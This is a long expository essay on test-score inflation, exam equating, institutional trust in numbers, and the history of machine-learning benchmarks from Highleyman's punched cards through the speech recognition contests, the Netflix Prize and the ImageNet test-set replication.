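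Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not carry over to other tests of the same subject. The evidence for it is weaker in reading than in mathematics. In reading, pupils scored at the same grade level on Tests B and C, although their percentile was slightly lower on Test C. The decline in mathematics scores between 1986 and 1990 doesn't prove that children knew less mathematics, because teachers may have been preparing them for Test C in 1986. Changes in the pupil population probably don't explain the decline, since the typical school's share of minority pupils changed by less than 2 percentage points.

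*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of this research, objects that much of the case for score inflation rests on one study of an unidentified district with unidentified tests, which nobody can go back and check. Koretz and colleagues say that they had to promise secrecy to get access, and that another district withdrew weeks before testing for fear that people would recognise it. But the pattern has also appeared in Kentucky. Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that fourth-grade reading scores on the state's test had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while scores on the national assessment, which carried no rewards or penalties for schools, had not improved at all.

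Testing may harm lessons as well as scores. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by Koretz's co-author Lorrie Shepard, describes earlier studies in which schools tested only simple skills and teachers did not spend time on more demanding kinds of thinking.

### How examination boards keep scores comparable

An examination board has to replace its questions every year because candidates would otherwise learn the old ones, so it can't tell from the marks alone whether candidates have improved or the new questions were easier. Boards control as much as they can and adjust for the rest.

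Boards hold examinations under controlled conditions. Printers deliver the papers in sealed packets, candidates start at the same hour and have the same time, and invigilators watch them. Boards also adjust scores through equating, which puts different versions of an examination on the same scale. One common method uses anchor questions, which the board keeps secret and repeats from one year to the next. Since these questions have not changed, any difference in how candidates do on them should come from the candidates.

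Suppose a board sets a paper worth 100 marks each year, along with the same 20 anchor questions. The results are:

- In 2025 candidates average 12 on the anchor questions and 60 on that year's paper.
- In 2026 candidates average 13 on the anchor questions and 58 on the new paper.

The 2026 candidates averaged one mark more than the 2025 candidates on the anchor questions, so their lower average on the paper, 58 compared with 60, is not evidence of falling standards. In the 2025 results, candidates who were one mark ahead on the anchor questions were, on average, 4 marks ahead on the paper. The board therefore estimates that the 2026 group would have averaged 60 + 4 = 64 on the 2025 paper. Since they averaged 58 on their own, the board treats the new paper as 6 marks harder and adds 6 marks to every 2026 score, so a candidate with 70 gets 76.

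This is the simplest form of equating. Boards often stretch or compress the scale as well, because a paper can be harder for weak candidates but no harder for strong ones.

Anchor questions need to stay secret because a leak can inflate every candidate's mark. Suppose the 2026 candidates were no better than those of 2025, and scored 13 on the anchor questions only because some of them had seen a few in advance. The new paper would then be only 2 marks harder, but the board would still add 6, so every candidate would get 4 marks too many, including those who had not seen the questions. Boards therefore look for any anchor question that has suddenly become easier relative to the others, and drop it. Researchers who give published human examinations to language models do not have this protection.

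Examination boards in England can't safely reuse questions as anchor questions, because they publish their papers after the examinations. Each year, senior examiners look at candidates' work and at the same pupils' earlier examination results, then decide how many marks a grade requires. Since 2017, a sample of 16-year-olds has also taken the National Reference Test, whose questions stay secret and largely the same from year to year.

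Equating helps make scores comparable, but it could not have exposed the score inflation in Koretz's district. The two versions of Test B agreed almost perfectly, so a board could have equated them easily. Pupils had learnt things that helped them on both versions but much less on other mathematics tests, and this could be discovered only by giving them a different kind of test.

### Why institutions turn to fixed rules

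Institutions rely heavily on numbers even though people can inflate and game them. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professionals adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders do not trust them to decide for themselves, while experts who are secure prefer to use their discretion. The more usual explanation is that numbers are more accurate than judgement.

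One of his cases is British life insurance in the nineteenth century. Members of Parliament wanted uniform rules to show whether a company could pay its claims. The actuaries, who calculated for a living, opposed them. They told a select committee that a sound company depended on "judgment and discretion" and that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors", according to a passage quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024). One of them, Charles Ansell, feared that the government would appoint "gentlemen of high mathematical talents" fresh from university, with no experience of the business. The actuaries were respectable enough to win the argument for a long time. An 1870 law made companies publish their accounts but let them choose their own methods.

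The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and levees, was in a weaker position. Railways, power companies and rival government agencies accused it of favouring projects that suited powerful politicians. From 1936 the law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Over the next decades the Corps and its rivals worked out increasingly detailed rules for calculating both, including how to value a day's fishing. In Porter's account, the Corps's engineers needed these rules to defend their choice of dam against people who suspected political favouritism, though they could have built a sound dam without them.

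Porter links this taste for impersonal rules to pluralism, democracy and distrust, above all in the United States. The distrust is often deserved. In the early 1920s Harvard admitted students largely by examination, and the share of Jewish students rose. Its president thought there were too many Jewish students, and in 1926 the university began to weigh "character" in admissions. Their share then fell sharply. Examination marks would have been harder to manipulate for that purpose. American officials who funded research on speech recognition in the 1980s also turned to scores, partly because critics doubted their judgement.

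But an impersonal rule does not always win people's trust. When England cancelled its school examinations in 2020 because of the pandemic, teachers estimated the grades their pupils would have got. The regulator thought the estimates too generous and adjusted them with a formula based largely on each school's past results. This lowered about 39 per cent of A-level grades, which decide university places. Pupils protested that their grades depended on how earlier pupils at their school had done, and within days the government went back to the teachers' estimates. The share of A and A* grades rose from 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent, so the regulator had been right that teachers were generous. Porter's account explains why an institution under suspicion adopts a rule, but the people affected may still ask whether the rule measures anything about them.

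### What tests predict and whom they find

Porter's argument is about why institutions adopt numbers. It leaves open whether the numbers are good, though for some purposes they are better than the judgement they replace.

David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large school district in Florida that ran special classes for gifted children. Until 2005, children usually got in only if a teacher or parent nominated them for an IQ test. The district then began giving every second-grader a short screening test and sent those who did well for the full IQ test. The rate at which children entered the programme rose by 180 per cent among poor children, 130 per cent among Hispanic children and 80 per cent among black children, with no change in the standard they had to meet. Teachers and parents had overlooked many able children. When the district later cut back the screening to save money, the gains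 largely disappeared.

Testing is more contested in university admissions. Many American universities stopped requiring the SAT or ACT in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres. Critics welcomed the change because children of rich parents score much higher on average. MIT brought the requirement back in 2022, saying the scores helped it judge whether applicants could handle its compulsory mathematics.

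A January 2024 study by John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and colleagues added to the case. At a group of highly selective private universities, students with the top SAT score of 1600 had first-year grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those with 1200, even when the researchers compared students of similar backgrounds. The first-year grades of students with perfect school grades and those with a school average of 3.2 differed by less than 0.1 points. Students from richer and poorer families who had the same SAT score also got similar grades at university. If coaching had inflated richer students' scores, they should have got lower grades than poorer students with the same scores.

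The other was a report by four professors at Dartmouth College. The college had let applicants choose whether to send their scores, and hundreds from disadvantaged backgrounds had withheld scores in the 1400s, apparently because they thought them too low. Admissions officers compare a score with the results at the applicant's school, so a 1400 from a school where most pupils scored far lower would have counted in the applicant's favour. Dartmouth restored the requirement a week after the report. Yale, Brown and Harvard also decided that spring to require test scores again, though Yale accepted other examinations in place of the SAT.

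In Chicago, by contrast, Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark reported in 2020 that school grades predicted college completion about five times as strongly as ACT scores did. They had followed about 55,000 graduates of the city's public high schools who went on to four-year colleges. The two findings are compatible because nearly everyone admitted to Dartmouth had excellent school grades, which leaves little in the grades to tell them apart, while grades in Chicago varied widely. The outcomes being predicted were also different. Finishing a degree takes years of turning up and handing in work, and school grades reflect those habits much more than a three-hour test does.

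## Shared test sets and contests from 1959 to 2009

Examination boards had been giving thousands of candidates the same exam for about a century before computer scientists began testing programs on the same data. In the 1950s, several American laboratories were working on machines that could read handwriting, and each tested its method on characters it had collected itself. A laboratory that collected neat handwriting could report a high score for a poor method, and other laboratories could not check the result. Testing on shared data began with a box of punched cards, spread through military contracts in the 1980s, and reached the general public in 2006 through a contest with a million-dollar prize.

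### Fifty writers and 1,800 characters

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs, the telephone company's research centre, built a scanner so that people could test a method of reading characters before building a machine for it. They asked 50 people to write the 26 capital letters and the ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters. The scanner turned each character into a 12 by 12 grid of black or white points, and they stored the grids on punched cards.

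One method they tried came from Woody Bledsoe and a colleague. In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, Bledsoe and Browning (1959) pointed out that many reading devices of the time could handle only one typeface or needed magnetic ink, and they wanted something more general. Their program grouped the points of an image into random pairs, each with four possible states, from both white to both black. In training, it recorded which states each pair had shown for each letter. Given a new character, it counted for each letter how many pairs were in a state recorded for that letter, and chose the letter with the highest count.

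Bledsoe and Browning reported that their method read 78.4 per cent of hand-printed characters correctly. When Highleyman and Kamentsky copied it and ran it on their own cards, it read 19.6 per cent, according to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang 2024), a history of competitive testing in AI. The drop showed that the first figure was a poor guide to how the method would do on other people's writing, but it did not prove that anyone had made a mistake, because the two tests used different handwriting.

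Bledsoe thought the new figure suspiciously low and asked for the data, so Highleyman posted him the cards. Bledsoe then trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. This may have been the first use of separate training and test data in machine learning. Dividing the cards by writer made the test harder than dividing the characters at random, because the program would then have trained on samples from every test writer. It also brought the test closer to the task of reading a stranger's writing.

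After adjusting his settings, Bledsoe got about 40 per cent right, roughly twice what Highleyman and Kamentsky had got with his method. Even on shared data, a method's score still depended on whether the person running it knew how to tune it. Others soon tried the same characters. Apart from the 19.6 per cent, the results in the table come from *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, which gives them as error rates.

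| Who read the characters | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Highleyman and Kamentsky's copy of Bledsoe and Browning's method | 19.6 |
| Bledsoe, with the same method | about 40 |
| Stanford Research Institute, by finding the most similar known character | 52.5 |
| Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation | 58.3 |
| Stanford Research Institute, with a trained system that looked for edges | 68.3 |
| People | 84.3 |

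Chow used the same 40 training writers and ten test writers as Bledsoe, so their two scores are the easiest to compare. Each test writer supplied 36 characters, for a total of 360. If each character is treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3.7 points, and Chow's lead was 18 points. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only ten test writers, and one writer's unusual handwriting can cause errors on all 36 of their characters.

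In the bottom row, people misread about one character in six, partly because a grid of 12 by 12 points lost so much detail. The Stanford team concluded that a useful dataset would need a grid of at least 20 by 20 and hundreds or thousands of samples of each character. Bledsoe had also blamed the small number of samples and guessed that a good result might take a thousand alphabets.

In 1963 Highleyman offered copies of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called the data "an unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and wrote that a formal standard ought to be well thought out and more complete. Orr and Kang argue that researchers adopted the cards because they were available, and that users of a standard tend to forget how casually it came about.

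It is unclear how many people used them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* puts the number of copies at perhaps fewer than twenty, while Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, counts more than 50 requests by August 1967. Nagy's figure is probably better because he was surveying laboratories about test data for an engineers' society that month, though some requests may not have led to a copy. His respondents said that reference data were "long overdue", but the society did not advertise its first six datasets until January 1972. It had sold 60 copies by June 1973.

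### The speech recognition contests

Shared datasets let researchers check one another's work, but funders still had to rely on what the researchers told them. This became a serious problem in speech recognition. John Pierce, a senior manager at Bell Labs, attacked the field in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, writing that people who worked on speech recognition behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He thought they built elaborate systems, ran them and learnt nothing definite. He also thought a machine could not transcribe ordinary speech without something like a human listener's knowledge of the language, and he compared the field's attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

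The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, nevertheless funded a speech programme from 1971 to 1976. The teams tested their systems on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare, and DARPA did not fund a sequel. It returned to speech research in 1986 under a programme manager named Charles Wayne, who planned to answer critics like Pierce by having every team work on the same task with the same training recordings. The standards agency now called NIST, which built no competing system and had no stake in the result, would test all the systems on recordings the teams had not heard. This arrangement became known as the common task framework.

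NIST's staff knew the right answers beforehand because people had transcribed each speaker's words. A laboratory could hardly claim that its recogniser worked and the transcript was wrong. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) point out that this kind of standardization reduces the ambiguity behind Harry Collins's experimenter's regress. They also argue that benchmarking later narrowed AI research.

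The examiners also had to settle what counted as an error. They used the word error rate, which compares the recogniser's output with the correct transcript:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The scoring program aligns the two texts to give the fewest errors. Suppose a speaker says "show the ships that are in the gulf" and the recogniser outputs "show chips that are now in the gulf". It left out "the", replaced "ships" with "chips" and added "now", making three errors in eight words, or 37.5 per cent. A laboratory that ignored added words could have reported 25 per cent for the same output. If a recogniser adds enough words, its error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

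The measure weights all three errors in the example equally, although a naval officer would hardly miss "the" and might be badly confused by "chips". It also doesn't measure understanding, so a system that got the words right could do well in Wayne's contests without meeting Pierce's objection about knowledge of the language.

For the main contests, speakers read out questions of the sort a naval officer might put to a database of ships, using a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Two kinds of system competed. In a rule-based system, experts studied charts of the sound energy in speech and wrote down how to recognise each vowel and consonant. A statistical system took its knowledge from recordings and transcripts. It looked for the words W that made this product as large as possible:

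P(sound given W) × P(W)

The first part is the probability that someone saying W would produce the recorded sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say W. Suppose the sound fits "how many chips are in port" three times as well as "how many ships are in port", but the second sentence is a hundred times more common in questions to the navy. The system then chooses "ships".

In 1987 Carnegie Mellon University entered Angel, a system built on experts' rules, and the company BBN entered Byblos, a statistical one. Byblos made fewer errors, but it had an easier task because it had trained on recordings of the people who spoke in the test, while Angel had not. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon introduced Sphinx, a statistical system that also worked for unfamiliar speakers, so this difference could no longer excuse the rule-based approach's worse results. Sphinx's main builder, Kai-Fu Lee,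 reported that it got 96 per cent of words right when statistics on which words tended to follow others narrowed its choice to, in effect, about 20 words at each step. Without those statistics, it had to choose among 997 words and got 71 per cent right. Comparisons between laboratories therefore meant little unless the examiners fixed this condition as well. Within a few years the statistical approach had taken over the programme.

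Funders liked the contests because they could follow progress without trusting anyone's description of it. Pierce had said that people sold such work with glamour and deceit. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, alluded to this when he wrote that Wayne's project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Wayne could show his superiors a graph of falling error rates. This fits Theodore Porter's account of officials who adopt numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement. Some officials in other agencies were still unimpressed and said that measuring would not turn water into gasoline.

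The researchers were used to choosing their own problems and complained about losing that freedom. One comparison, which Orr and Kang take from Church, was with "being in first grade again", told what to do and then tested over and over. The complaints faded as people found the scores useful for their own work. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour on recordings they had set aside. They would make a small change, keep it if the error rate fell, and try another. Some laboratories joined the contests without DARPA funding.

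An examiner who is neutral between laboratories may still use an unrepresentative sample of speakers. The programme also produced TIMIT, a set of 6,300 recorded sentences released on CD-ROM in December 1988 and already divided into training and test parts. Its 630 speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments. According to its documentation, 70 per cent were men, 578 were white and 26 were black. A low error rate on such recordings was weak evidence of how well a recogniser would work for the country as a whole, and early systems did work worse for some groups than for others.

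### Test sets without an examiner

Outside the military programmes, researchers downloaded data and evaluated their own results. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online in 1987 because he thought it ridiculous that nobody had provided such a service. His collection became very popular, but at a conference in 1995 Lorenza Saitta, an Italian computer scientist, complained that it let people publish dull papers about tiny improvements on old methods.

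MNIST, the best-known of these test sets, appeared in 1998 and gave handwriting researchers the quantity of data that Bledsoe had wanted. It has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Its makers took them from a NIST collection in which Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits, and mixed the two groups. As *Datasets* explains, a poor score on the original division could have meant that a program learnt badly, or that it learnt well but could not cope with a new kind of writer. The makers wanted to study the learning alone. Mixing the groups gave a cleaner comparison between methods but less information about how programs would handle a new kind of writer.

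One of the makers, Yann LeCun, kept a list of results on his website. In February 1999 the error rates on it ranged from 12 per cent for a simple method to 0.7 per cent for an elaborate one. The list was effectively a leaderboard, though it offered no prize and had no secret test set.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006, Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its program Cinematch recommended films to customers based on the ratings, from one to five stars, they had given other films. Netflix's engineers had run out of ideas for improving Cinematch, and in October the company promised $1 million to the first team whose predictions of customers' ratings were 10 per cent better than Cinematch's. It also released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films.

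Netflix measured the predictions by their root mean squared error, or RMSE. To calculate it, take the difference between each predicted rating and the real one, square it, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √( sum of (predicted − actual)² / n )

A program that misses by one star on each of four films has an RMSE of √(4/4) = 1. A program that gets three films exactly right and misses the fourth by two stars also has an RMSE of √((0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4) = 1. Because the errors are squared, one two-star miss counts as much as four one-star misses. Scoring by the average miss would have put the second program ahead, with 0.5 stars against 1.

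Using each film's average rating as the prediction gave an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the final test data, so a team had to reach 0.8572 to win, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star.

Netflix withheld nearly three million further ratings. Entrants could see which customer had rated which film and on what date, but not the number of stars, and they submitted predictions for the whole set. Netflix used half of these ratings to calculate public leaderboard scores and the other half to decide the winner, without revealing which ratings were in which half. Entrants therefore had no direct information about their scores on the deciding half.

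About 40,000 teams registered, and 5,169 of them submitted a total of 44,014 sets of predictions. The leading teams relied heavily on matrix factorization, in which a program gives every film and every customer a short list of numbers, all of the same length. To predict a rating, it multiplies the film's list by the customer's list item by item and adds up the products. The program works out all the numbers from the ratings, without being told what any of them should represent. One number might turn out to reflect how violent a film is, and the matching number how much a customer likes violence. Researchers had proposed the method for films in 1998, but according to *Datasets*, it took the leaderboard to make clear that it beat the usual approach of looking for customers with similar tastes.

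On 26 June 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10 per cent mark, which gave its rivals 30 days to respond. Many of them merged into a team called The Ensemble. When the contest closed, The Ensemble led the public leaderboard with an error of 0.8553 to 0.8554. Both teams scored 0.8567 on the hidden half, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its predictions 20 minutes earlier.

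Netflix never used the winning system. It combined 104 algorithms, according to Orr and Kang, and the company's engineers found that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". They had already adopted two of the methods behind a 2007 interim prize, which had given them much of the benefit. The scoring rule did not include the cost of running a system, so teams were not penalized for adding algorithms.

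The company's needs had also changed. Netflix began streaming films in 2007 and could now see what people started, paused and abandoned. It became more interested in what customers would watch than in how they would rate it. A customer may give a documentary five stars but spend the evening watching a comedy. The winners had done what Netflix asked in 2006, and their score was sound evidence about ratings. But by 2009 predicting ratings was no longer the main problem, a failure of projection that nobody could have found by checking the arithmetic.

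Releasing the data also compromised some customers' privacy. Netflix had replaced customers' names with numbers, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the ratings with reviews people had posted under their own names on a film website. This identified several customers and everything they had rated. Lawsuits followed, and Netflix cancelled a second contest it had already announced.

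### How repeated submissions leak the answers

Netflix divided its hidden ratings in two because entrants can learn a little about the hidden answers from each public score. Suppose the city council lets developers submit answers for its 100 test letters as often as they like, and posts the score each time. If Finch's developer changes her answer for one letter and the score rises from 80 to 81, she knows which department that letter should go to. After a few hundred submissions, she could reach 100 without improving Finch.

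Organisers can make this trick slow with a larger test set and rounded scores, but a less obvious one still works. Imagine a contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers behind the public leaderboard:

1. An entrant submits 400 lists of random guesses. Each gets about 50 per cent right, give or take 0.8 points.
2. She keeps the lists that scored above 50 per cent, which will be about 200.
3. For each question, she takes the majority answer among the lists she kept.

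Every list she kept scored slightly better than chance on these 4,000 questions by luck, and the vote combines those small gains. Her combined list should get about 57 per cent on the public leaderboard. On a second set of hidden answers it would get 50 per cent, because she has learnt nothing about the subject. In a simulation based on the $3 million Heritage Health Prize, about 700 similar submissions were enough to climb from around 150th place into the top ten of the public ranking.

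Even an honest researcher who tries many small changes and keeps those that raise the score will keep some that help only on the particular test questions. Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who had worked on Highleyman's characters at Stanford, warned of this in their 1973 textbook and called it "training on the testing data". Statisticians say a program overfits when it fits the accidents of particular data, and here the whole research process overfits to the test set.

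*Patterns, predictions, and actions* calculates how far a system's score on a reused test set can be from its true accuracy. Suppose people evaluate k systems on the same n test questions. If they fix all the systems before seeing any score, the largest gap grows roughly in proportion to √(log k / n). If they use earlier scores to design later systems, the gap can grow in proportion to √(k / n). Going from 100 systems to 10,000 makes the first quantity about 1.4 times as large and the second ten times as large.

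In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy called the Ladder, an algorithm for running a leaderboard. The organiser chooses a margin, say 1 percentage point, and publishes a new score only if it beats the best so far by more than that. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best score. If the best is 80 per cent, someone whose entry scores 80.6 learns only that it did not beat the best by more than the margin, while someone whose entry scores 81.5 sees that score. Most of the 400 lists in the random-guess trick would then reveal no new information. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can improve at most 100 times, however many entries people send in, which limits how much information can leak.

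Blum and Hardt proved that, with the Ladder algorithm, the error of the best published score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The error also shrinks as the test set's size n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so a test set a thousand times larger cuts it to a tenth. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the algorithm and improved the rate to 1/n^0.4, which would cut the error to about a sixteenth. When Blum and Hardt ran the Ladder on the entries from a real contest, it still ranked them accurately. However, entrants can't see small but real gains. The two best Netflix teams differed by 0.0001 on the public leaderboard, and a Ladder with any useful margin would have shown no change.

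The danger may also be smaller in practice than the theory allows. Kaggle, a company founded in 2010, has run hundreds of contests that use one part of the hidden data for a public ranking and another part, only once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, compared the two rankings in more than a hundred of these contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Where it did occur, it was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy, except in a few contests where the test set was small or the two parts of the data differed in kind. The evidence was less clear for the very best entries.

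The Netflix scores are consistent with this. Cinematch, which nobody had tuned to the leaderboard, scored 0.0011 worse on the final half than on the public half, so the final half was slightly harder. The winning system scored 0.0013 worse. After almost three years and 44,014 submissions, overfitting to the public half explains at most a few ten-thousandths of a star of that gap. Each public score was based on well over a million ratings, so a single submission revealed very little.

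*Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests two reasons why ordinary research does less damage than the random-guess trick. Good systems tend to get the same questions wrong, so a thousand of them vary much less than a thousand lists of guesses. Researchers also mostly publish only when they have clearly beaten the previous best, so the field as a whole works a little like the Ladder.

The Kaggle evidence has limits, though. Kaggle restricts how often people may submit and awards prizes on the final ranking, so overfitting to the public ranking hurts an entrant's chance of winning. A company that advertises its public score has no such reason to avoid overfitting. The two parts of the hidden data in a Kaggle contest also usually come from the same source. Agreement between scores on the two parts shows that entrants have not overfit to the public part, but not that the ranking would hold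 on data from elsewhere.

Highleyman's cards let laboratories compare methods on the same handwriting. NIST scored systems itself instead of leaving that to the people who built them, which gave officials a score they could defend to their superiors. Netflix opened its contest to people no official or professor had selected. One of them, who called himself Simon Funk, described his version of matrix factorization on his website within months of the contest's start, and professional researchers adopted it because they could see his score on the leaderboard.

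## ImageNet and the difference between scores and rankings

The Netflix contest used only Netflix's ratings, so its leaderboard could not show whether the same teams would have led on another company's data. Researchers have checked this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the leading benchmark for image recognition. One group rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original method, and another trained the same kinds of program on different pictures. In both cases, scores fell a long way but the ranking of the programs hardly changed.

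### How the photographs got their labels

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, started ImageNet at Princeton around 2007 because she thought small datasets were holding image recognition back. She wanted to "map out the entire world of objects" (quoted in Hanna 2023). Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English compiled by Princeton psychologists and linguists. WordNet groups words that share a meaning, so "car" appears in one group with "automobile" and in another with "railcar". It also arranges these groups in a tree, in which a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog.

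For each noun, the team typed the word and its synonyms into image search engines, in English and several other languages. Many of the results were wrong, so somebody had to check every picture. Li first considered paying students $10 an hour, but estimated that the job would take them 90 years. She used Amazon Mechanical Turk instead, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Workers saw a definition and a page of candidate photographs, and clicked on the ones that showed the object. Koch and Peterson note that the website let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, which some have since regretted, and that no university project could have afforded the work otherwise.

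Workers made mistakes, so the team asked several people about each photograph and counted their votes. Some categories needed more votes than others, because a Burmese cat is harder to recognise than a cat. For each category, the team therefore had at least ten workers judge a sample of pictures, and used their agreement to estimate how likely a picture was to belong in the category, given the votes it received. It then collected votes on each remaining picture until that probability was high enough. When the team checked 80 categories, 99.7 per cent of the pictures were in the correct one. Jia Deng, Li and colleagues presented the first 3.2 million images, in 5,247 categories, in *ImageNet* (2009). The collection later grew to more than 14 million.

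The workers had answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture showed a husky. Programs tested on ImageNet have the harder task of choosing one label out of a thousand. A photograph of a husky pulling a sled could have passed the vote for "husky" or for "dogsled", and its label depended on which search had found it.

### The contest and the result of 2012

Li's group ran a yearly contest on part of the collection from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the contest drew entrants from more than fifty institutions in its first five years. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, well over a hundred of them dog breeds. The organisers scored the programs on 100,000 more photographs, whose labels they kept secret.

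Because many photographs show several things but have only one label, the organisers let a program make five guesses per picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures whose label is not among the five guesses. A program that answers "dogsled, husky, malamute, wolf, ski" for a photograph of a husky pulling a sled is right whether the label is "husky" or "dogsled". The rule also helps a program that can't tell similar breeds apart, because it can list several. The stricter measure, top-1 accuracy, counts only the first guess.

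In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the next team. With 100,000 test pictures, the standard error of that gap is less than 0.2 percentage points, so luck can't explain it. The comparison was slightly uneven because the winners had trained some of their programs on extra ImageNet pictures. Without those pictures their error was 16.4 per cent, which would still have won easily.

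Their program, AlexNet, was a neural network, which passes an image through layers of simple units and learns how strongly each unit should respond to the ones before it. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Most rivals used image features that researchers had designed by hand. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. AlexNet's makers trained it on graphics cards, which were designed for video games. This let them use 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's network.

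Error rates kept falling, to about 7 per cent in 2014 and a little over 2 per cent in 2017. In early 2015 researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.9 per cent and said they had surpassed human performance. The human figure, 5.1 per cent, came from one person. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had to learn the dog breeds and practised on 500 pictures before labelling 1,500 from the test set. A second volunteer, with less practice, got 12 per cent wrong on a smaller sample. Microsoft's result showed that a program could choose among ImageNet's labels slightly better than one practised person, which was poor evidence for the capability claim that computers now saw better than people.

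### Choices that dropped out of sight

Researchers who downloaded ImageNet got folders of pictures with a noun attached to each, but did not see the searches, votes or workers that produced them. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed recovering this missing information through genealogy, a kind of history that traces how something people now take for granted came about and whose values shaped it. They applied the method to ImageNet in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021) by analysing the texts in which its makers and admirers described it. They treat a dataset as infrastructure, which people rarely think about while it works.

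They found two assumptions in these texts, that collecting more data would solve object recognition and that researchers could settle what a picture means by computation. The texts also obscured much of the labelling work. A leaderboard shows who built the winning program but gives no information about the tens of thousands of people who sorted the pictures.

The choice of WordNet had consequences that went unnoticed for years. Its compilers had collected words, including words for things nobody can see. The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, including "kleptomaniac". No photograph can show that a stranger is a kleptomaniac, but the procedure still called for workers to vote on candidate images. After critics publicised such labels in 2019, ImageNet's team judged 1,593 of the categories for people offensive or otherwise unsafe and set about removing them. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*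 (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) also describes the original categories for people as highly problematic. Nobody could have discovered the problem from the leaderboard, because the contest had used only three categories of people, namely scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

The voting rule that made ImageNet's labels accurate also made the test easier, because it favoured pictures that were easy to recognise. A worker picking out lemons from a page of search results will readily spot a whole yellow lemon on a plate but may pass over one half hidden in a shopping bag. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, compared ImageNet with a version whose pictures they had chosen by caption alone. Programs trained on ImageNet did much worse on that version, and they concluded that choosing pictures by looking at them had left ImageNet with stereotypical and overly simple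 ones.

### Rebuilding the test set

By 2018 researchers had been tuning their programs to the same ImageNet pictures for years, and many suspected that the scores no longer meant much. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original test pictures, and used only those uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They copied the original instructions to workers and the page layout, which showed 48 candidate pictures, and had at least ten workers judge each picture. The new set had 10,000 pictures, ten for each category.

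They then ran existing programs on both sets without retraining them. The table gives the top-1 accuracy and rank of some of these programs on each set.

| Program | Original set (%) | New set (%) | Rank on original set | Rank on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
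| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

(The last row is a method from before AlexNet. Recht and colleagues wrote their own copy of it, which did worse than the published version.)

Programs generally lost between 10 and 14 points. With five guesses allowed, the best one fell from 96 to 90 per cent, which is about where the winner of the 2013 contest had been on the original pictures. But the order barely changed. The two programs that swapped places near the top had been less than half a point apart to begin with. Recht and colleagues could predict the new scores with a straight line:

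new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A program that scores 80 per cent on the original set should score about 68.6 on the new one, and a program that scores 70 should score 57.5. The better program's lead grows from 10 points to 11.1.

Chance can't account for the fall in scores, because with 10,000 pictures it would rarely move a score by more than a point. The results also count against a likelier explanation, that years of tuning to the old pictures had inflated the scores. In that case the newest programs should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. Recht and colleagues admit that this does not rule out overfitting that affects every program about equally.

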